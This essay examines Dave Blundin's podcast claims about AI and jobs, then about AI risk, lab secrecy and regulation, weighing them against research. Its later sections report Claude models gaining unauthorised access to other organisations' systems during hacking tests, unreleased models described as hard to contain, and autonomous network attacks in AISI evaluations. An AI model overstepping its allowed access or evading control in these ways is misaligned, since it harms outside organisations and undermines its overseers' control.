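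The guest was Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive who writes about AI and happiness. He predicted unemployment of 20% to 40% in some sectors within two to three years, and he called the panel's optimism "problems of privilege". This is a serious objection to the sprint, because most new companies fail. Someone who has just lost a job in claims processing and has rent to pay often can't try even once, while a founder with savings, contacts and a degree from MIT can try again. The panel nevertheless settled on entrepreneurship as the only lasting kind of job. Diamandis pointed out that 36% of Generation Z call themselves entrepreneurs, but that doesn't show how many could live on the income.

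Ismail answered Gawdat with the example of cash machines. In the usual telling, they reduced the number of tellers each bank branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and kept employing tellers. The example is less reassuring than it seems, because the number of tellers did fall later, once customers could bank on their phones. Ismail also described an Uber driver who had moved into renting out cars and managing Airbnb properties. This shows that some people adapt well, but Gawdat was worried about those who don't.

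Ismail has argued that change will be gradual, but in episode 221, in January 2026, he said markets would move so fast that all jobs would be gone, and people would have found other ways to live, before governments could step in.

Blundin has said much less about people who won't start a company. The panel discussed how a basic income might work in episode 176, but the summary doesn't include his view. In January Diamandis brought up Musk's prediction of "universal high income and social unrest" and said the unrest would continue until there were new social contracts. Blundin agreed but didn't propose any. When a listener asked which skills would remain defensible, he said that for at least the next two years there would be a gap in what AI could do, and that people who used the tools constantly would find and fill it. He declined to recommend physics or mathematics, and instead advised meeting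 a lot of people, making great friends and keeping up with the news.

This suits an ambitious graduate in Cambridge. The retraining he urged on chief executives is more useful to a 50-year-old payroll clerk, but only if the employer will pay for it and still needs the clerk afterwards.

### Three times the output, a third of the staff

In February 2026 Blundin made a better argument about jobs, because it doesn't require AI to replace anyone outright. He had just come from three board meetings at companies whose plans affected 1,100 people. In episode 232 of Moonshots, a speaker who must be Blundin said that staff used to ask whether AI could do their jobs and conclude that it couldn't. Now they could see it making them three times as productive. He told them this was "the same thing", because a company needs only a third of its people unless it triples its output. He hoped the companies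 would grow, but he didn't expect big banks and insurers to triple in size in time.

The arithmetic is right. The number of people a company needs is its output divided by the output per person, so if productivity triples and sales rise by half, it needs half its staff. But the tripling is doubtful. If AI makes people three times as fast at half of their work and doesn't speed up the rest, the whole job takes two thirds as long, so the company needs a third fewer people for the same output, not two thirds fewer. Meetings, approvals and dealing with customers can easily make up the half that AI doesn't speed up.

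Someone, apparently that week's guest, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, replied that big companies wouldn't become fully efficient very fast and that they had already had plenty of chances to do so. Horowitz had said earlier in the episode that he would be very surprised if companies outside Silicon Valley completely changed how they worked within one to five years, because even companies inside it had changed slowly.

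Blundin can push companies to adopt AI harder than most people can. In *The AI CEO Arrives*, recorded the same week, he said that setting strategy takes only about a tenth of a chief executive's time and that AI could already do a lot of the rest. That quarter, he was tying chief executives' pay to collecting detailed data on what everyone in their companies did, so that AI could judge whether people were using their time well. Few boards go that far, so his own companies may be a misleading guide to how quickly others will adopt AI.

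### Who said 99%?

The most extreme forecast linked to Blundin comes from episode 247, in April 2026. *Dave Blundin Claims 99% of White-Collar Jobs Replaceable Within Two Years* (2026), a brief from AICV, a site about AI in California's Coachella Valley, attributes the forecast to him in its headline but to Diamandis in its text. During the episode, Blundin described a poll of the panel in which Diamandis reportedly put the probability that AI could replace a randomly chosen white-collar job within two years at 99%.

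The brief's text is more specific than its headline, so the 99% figure is probably Diamandis's, but the brief is second-hand and contradicts itself. A separate machine summary of the same episode, Moonshots' *Elon Musk vs. Sam Altman, AI Job Loss, and OpenAI’s $852B Valuation*, doesn't mention the poll. It would be unsafe to attribute the figure to Blundin without checking the recording.

According to the brief, Blundin said repeatedly, and without qualification, that AI would very soon be capable of all white-collar work. Ismail and Wissner-Gross didn't directly dispute this, but they raised the difficulty of adopting new technology, the variety of work within any one role, and the chance that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. These objections are about deployment, so a person could accept all of them and still agree with Blundin about capability.

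News discussed in the same episode supports them. Jobs for software engineers were rebounding, while employers cut staff in marketing, sales and customer relations. Programming is the office work that AI does best, so on a simple reading of Blundin's argument, programming jobs should have been shrinking fastest. Cheaper software seems to have led companies to want more of it, and his own arithmetic allows for jobs to survive that way.

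### What employers have done so far

If white-collar work disappeared at a steady rate between May 2025 and 2030, as Blundin's straight line implies, about a third of it would be gone by December 2026. Nothing close to that has happened. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found no widespread displacement, although employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Brynjolfsson is on Link Ventures' team page, but the finding of no widespread displacement does not favor Blundin's forecast.

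The Banque de France found a similar pattern in "Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people" (October 2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount. The two results are compatible. Suppose a company of 1,000 people loses 100 a year and normally replaces them. If it hires only 80, applicants face a 20% drop in hiring, but headcount falls by just 2%.

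AI may not be the whole cause. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, Head Topics reported in "StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline" (November 2026). A generally weak market for young workers would produce some of the same figures. But it is harder to explain the American and French differences between more and less exposed jobs that way, so AI probably accounts for part of the gap in those countries.

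Company reports also suggest slow deployment. In McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. An Nvidia survey that the hosts discussed in April was more favorable, with 88% of companies using AI reporting higher revenue. But Nvidia sells AI chips, its figure covers only companies that already use AI, and revenue can rise without any gain in profit. If AI were tripling productivity across whole companies, far more than 37% of them should see an effect on profit.

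None of this rules out Blundin's end point of 2028 or 2029. New technologies often spread slowly at first and then quickly, so a very bad 2029 could still follow a quiet 2026. But the evidence does count against a straight-line path and against describing 2026 as "like nothing we've ever seen". It also suggests that his main advice to employers is aimed at the wrong people, because retraining protects those who already have a job, and the clearest losses so far are among young people who don't yet have one.

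## What does he say about AI risk, safety and regulation?

Blundin expects AI to become dangerous soon, but he wants people to use more of it and opposes attempts to block data centres. The danger he describes is misuse, in which someone with bad intentions gets help from a very capable model. He has said much less about misalignment, which is AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend. His fullest remarks on risk come from episode 248 of Moonshots, recorded on April 16, 2026.

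### From danger to secrecy

Diamandis opened that discussion with Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Its score for how much developers disclose about their models had dropped from 58 to 40, and documented incidents in which AI systems caused harm had risen from 233 to 362. He asked whether the fall in transparency was a concern.

The answer must be Blundin's, because the exchange identifies the other three hosts. He said the trend wouldn't reverse and incidents would go "way way up". He thought it inevitable that models would become smart enough during 2026 to be a terrorist threat, including through biological and chemical weapons. He gave this danger, along with self-improvement, as the reason American labs had stopped publishing papers and turned their research inward. He said the labs were also underselling what their models could do because only 23% of the public was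 optimistic about AI.

This answer combines two motives that would lead a lab to behave differently. If it fears terrorists, it will keep its methods and models secret but can still announce what they achieve, whereas if it fears the public, it will play down the achievements.

Wissner-Gross had just given a commercial explanation for the secrecy. He said Western labs have little reason to publish because they are ahead, and that the two sides might swap habits if China overtook them. An hour later a host, evidently Blundin, came close to the same explanation. He was surprised that Google had published TurboQuant, a method for shrinking the working memory of language models. He said Google had stopped publishing after OpenAI used Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to build a trillion-dollar company. That explanation rests on fear of competitors,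 and the publication of TurboQuant shows that "absolutely not publishing papers anymore" was an exaggeration.

### Hacking and biological weapons

Blundin's weapons forecast extends to the end of 2026, but he didn't explain what would count as a threat. It could mean that a model can help with an attack, or that someone has used a model in an attack.

The clearest evidence of ability is in hacking, which he didn't mention in his answer. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated company networks. Around the time he spoke, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these, a small and weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that by December two OpenAI models had broken into a much harder network in every completed run. That network had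 stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so a criminal using the public version would have a harder time. But this is a very large improvement in less than eight months, and it supports Blundin's general expectation.

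It is weaker evidence about biological weapons. A model can carry out a whole cyberattack in software, whereas someone making a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Two AISI studies from October 2026 deal with the safeguards. In one, researchers tested the effect of filtering the training data of open-weight protein models, which anyone can download. The filtering worked, but someone might be able to undo it with further training. In the other, they tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If agents can do that, restricting access to the original tools gives less protection.

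These studies make his concern more plausible, but they don't settle how much a model would help a terrorist produce a working weapon. His forecast about biological and chemical weapons remains unproven.

### What the labs keep back

Blundin also appears to have predicted that the public would lose access to the best models. In episode 248, while describing his advice to three Princeton students, a speaker who is probably Blundin said people still had the "absolute best" models but would have less access in a couple of years. He saw this as a reason for the students to start a company immediately. But people already lacked access to the best models, since Wissner-Gross had begun the episode by asking for access to Mythos, a stronger model than the one Anthropic had just released.

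The forecast itself looks good. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who told her that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that people there are debating whether to keep future models for internal use. But their reason differs from Blundin's. They said the models have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and they worry about what the models themselves might do, even without a terrorist using them.

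His claim about underselling has less support. As Mills notes, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased version of Claude, which a company trying to play down its models would be unlikely to allow. Leaders at both companies have also warned publicly about the pace of development. They may still be hiding stronger results, but they do little to encourage the view that AI is weak.

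The labs do withhold technical detail, for another reason as well. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Its motive may have been commercial caution, concern that a faster race would be more dangerous, or both. But METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment and unreleased models in more than 80 pages. "Turned inward" therefore fairly describes how the labs treat their methods, but it overstates their silence about danger.

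Secrecy may also gain little time. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI cautioned that open models might not match closed models' more recent jumps as quickly.

Blundin likes openness. He spoke warmly of China's "open entrepreneurial economy" and said he had installed an open version of TurboQuant straight away. That preference is awkward if models become a weapons threat, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and better compression lets them run it on cheaper hardware. In the remarks that are identifiably his in the episode, he doesn't address whether governments should restrict open models.

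### Misalignment and a pause

In episode 248, Diamandis asked about Anthropic's figures on misaligned behaviour in its new model, Opus 4.7. Wissner-Gross replied by describing research in which a weaker model had successfully supervised a stronger one, and he hoped people could control superintelligence in the same way. Blundin didn't pursue the idea.

Blundin didn't take a position on pausing AI development either. Wissner-Gross called a pause self-defeating because rivals would race ahead, and Ismail objected that it would deny treatment to patients AI might save. Diamandis turned to Blundin right after Wissner-Gross spoke, but Blundin talked about the people who run the labs.

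A possible exception on manipulation is a clip in the opening montage of episode 221 (January 2026), which describes models as "incredibly convincing and capable of manipulating people already". The Moonshots transcript attributes the clip to Blundin, but the same page lists it as a quotation from Sam Altman, so it is poor evidence of Blundin's opinion. He gave his clearest reservation about AI's effect on the mind in episode 248, when he said he was probably the only host who would refuse a brain implant connected to AI, even after 100 people had used it safely. He could already barely keep up with his agents, and he feared the implant would work like a drug, making him feel that he understood everything.

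Misalignment deserves more attention than that, because it has already caused incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor security for the first three cases and for a separate one at AISI. It also blamed two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

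These cases fit Blundin's forecast of more incidents, but no terrorist was involved. They also count against his description of labs as secretive, because Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts after its first search missed one of the four cases, and published the result.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and found its case far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

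By their reasoning, the main grounds for thinking the risk is low will soon disappear if AI improves as fast as Blundin expects. He then needs another reason to be calm about misalignment, and he didn't offer one in April.

### Public anger and data centres

Six days before the recording, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco, and three days later someone fired shots at an Altman property. Blundin sympathized with the heads of the labs. He said they are "just regular people" and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had never intended to become a political figure or a target. He called it tragic that they lacked security and that their addresses were easy to find.

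He had much less sympathy for people who object to data centres. Diamandis reported that Maine's legislature had passed an 18-month moratorium on new ones. In response, Blundin called Vermont senator Bernie Sanders's attempt to stop construction nationally "nuts, absolutely crazy". He loved the response of neighbouring New Hampshire, which by his account rejected a one-year moratorium and instead gave people and businesses a right to use AI. He accused politicians of creating drama over electricity prices. His solution was to force data centres to generate their own power, which was the most specific regulation he proposed in the discussion.

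Some of the drama comes from voters. Diamandis had just described a town in Missouri where voters threw out four council members who had approved a $6 billion data centre. In November, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, according to Political Wire ("Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure", November 2026). Making data centres supply their own electricity could protect other customers from higher bills, but if they burn gas, neighbours get more air pollution, which opponents also complain about.

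Blundin was also too dismissive about water. He said chip factories use a lot of it, while a data centre just circulates "a bucket of water". That is roughly true of closed cooling systems, but many data centres cool by evaporation, which uses up water and can matter a great deal in a dry area. He also has some connection to the industry. Later in the episode, a host who is evidently Blundin said a former head of "our incubator" had started a data-centre business that was doing very well and was short of capital.

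Two of the episode's remarks on public opinion and government come from unidentified speakers, and either could be Blundin's. In one, a host contrasted American pessimism about AI with China, where 80% of people are optimistic, and concluded that "something in the system" explained the difference. In the other, a speaker said government agencies would have to regulate thousands of times faster to keep up with AI. Blundin's identifiable remarks in April don't include a position on federal rules for AI models themselves.

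He said that 99% of the people you meet on the street are "underreacting and unaware". In episode 253, that spring, he argued that underreacting to AI is more dangerous than overreacting. This is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to learn the tools, since wasting a few weekends is better than losing a career. It is less helpful to his side as a guide for governments, because a supporter of a pause could use the same argument to say that a year's unnecessary delay is better than a catastrophe.

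### Autonomous weapons and "intentional future design"

In episode 176 of Moonshots (June 2025), the panel agreed that every nation was building autonomous weapons, whether or not others held back. The podcast's summary attributes this view to the group, so Blundin's own reasoning is unknown. Events since then mostly support the panel's pessimism. In November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments agreed to start drafting international rules but didn't decide whether the rules would be legally binding ("U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty," The Science Diplomat, November 2026).

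Blundin himself called for "intentional future design". He compared the expected spending on AI, about a trillion dollars a year, with mobilisation for the Second World War. The comparison suggests that people should choose what they want from AI before spending so much on it, but the summary doesn't record who he thought should choose. Wartime governments directed their economies towards an agreed goal, whereas most AI spending comes from competing companies whose goals may conflict with one another and with the public's.

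In episode 221, he argued that the choices of a few people like Steve Jobs, who he said had decided that everyone would use a phone with a flat screen and no buttons, now change the course of eight billion lives. Later he recalled a recent visit to the ruins of ancient Rome, which he said had lasted a thousand years and then "died of monarchy", and tried to relate that to the amount of change and risk in the world today.
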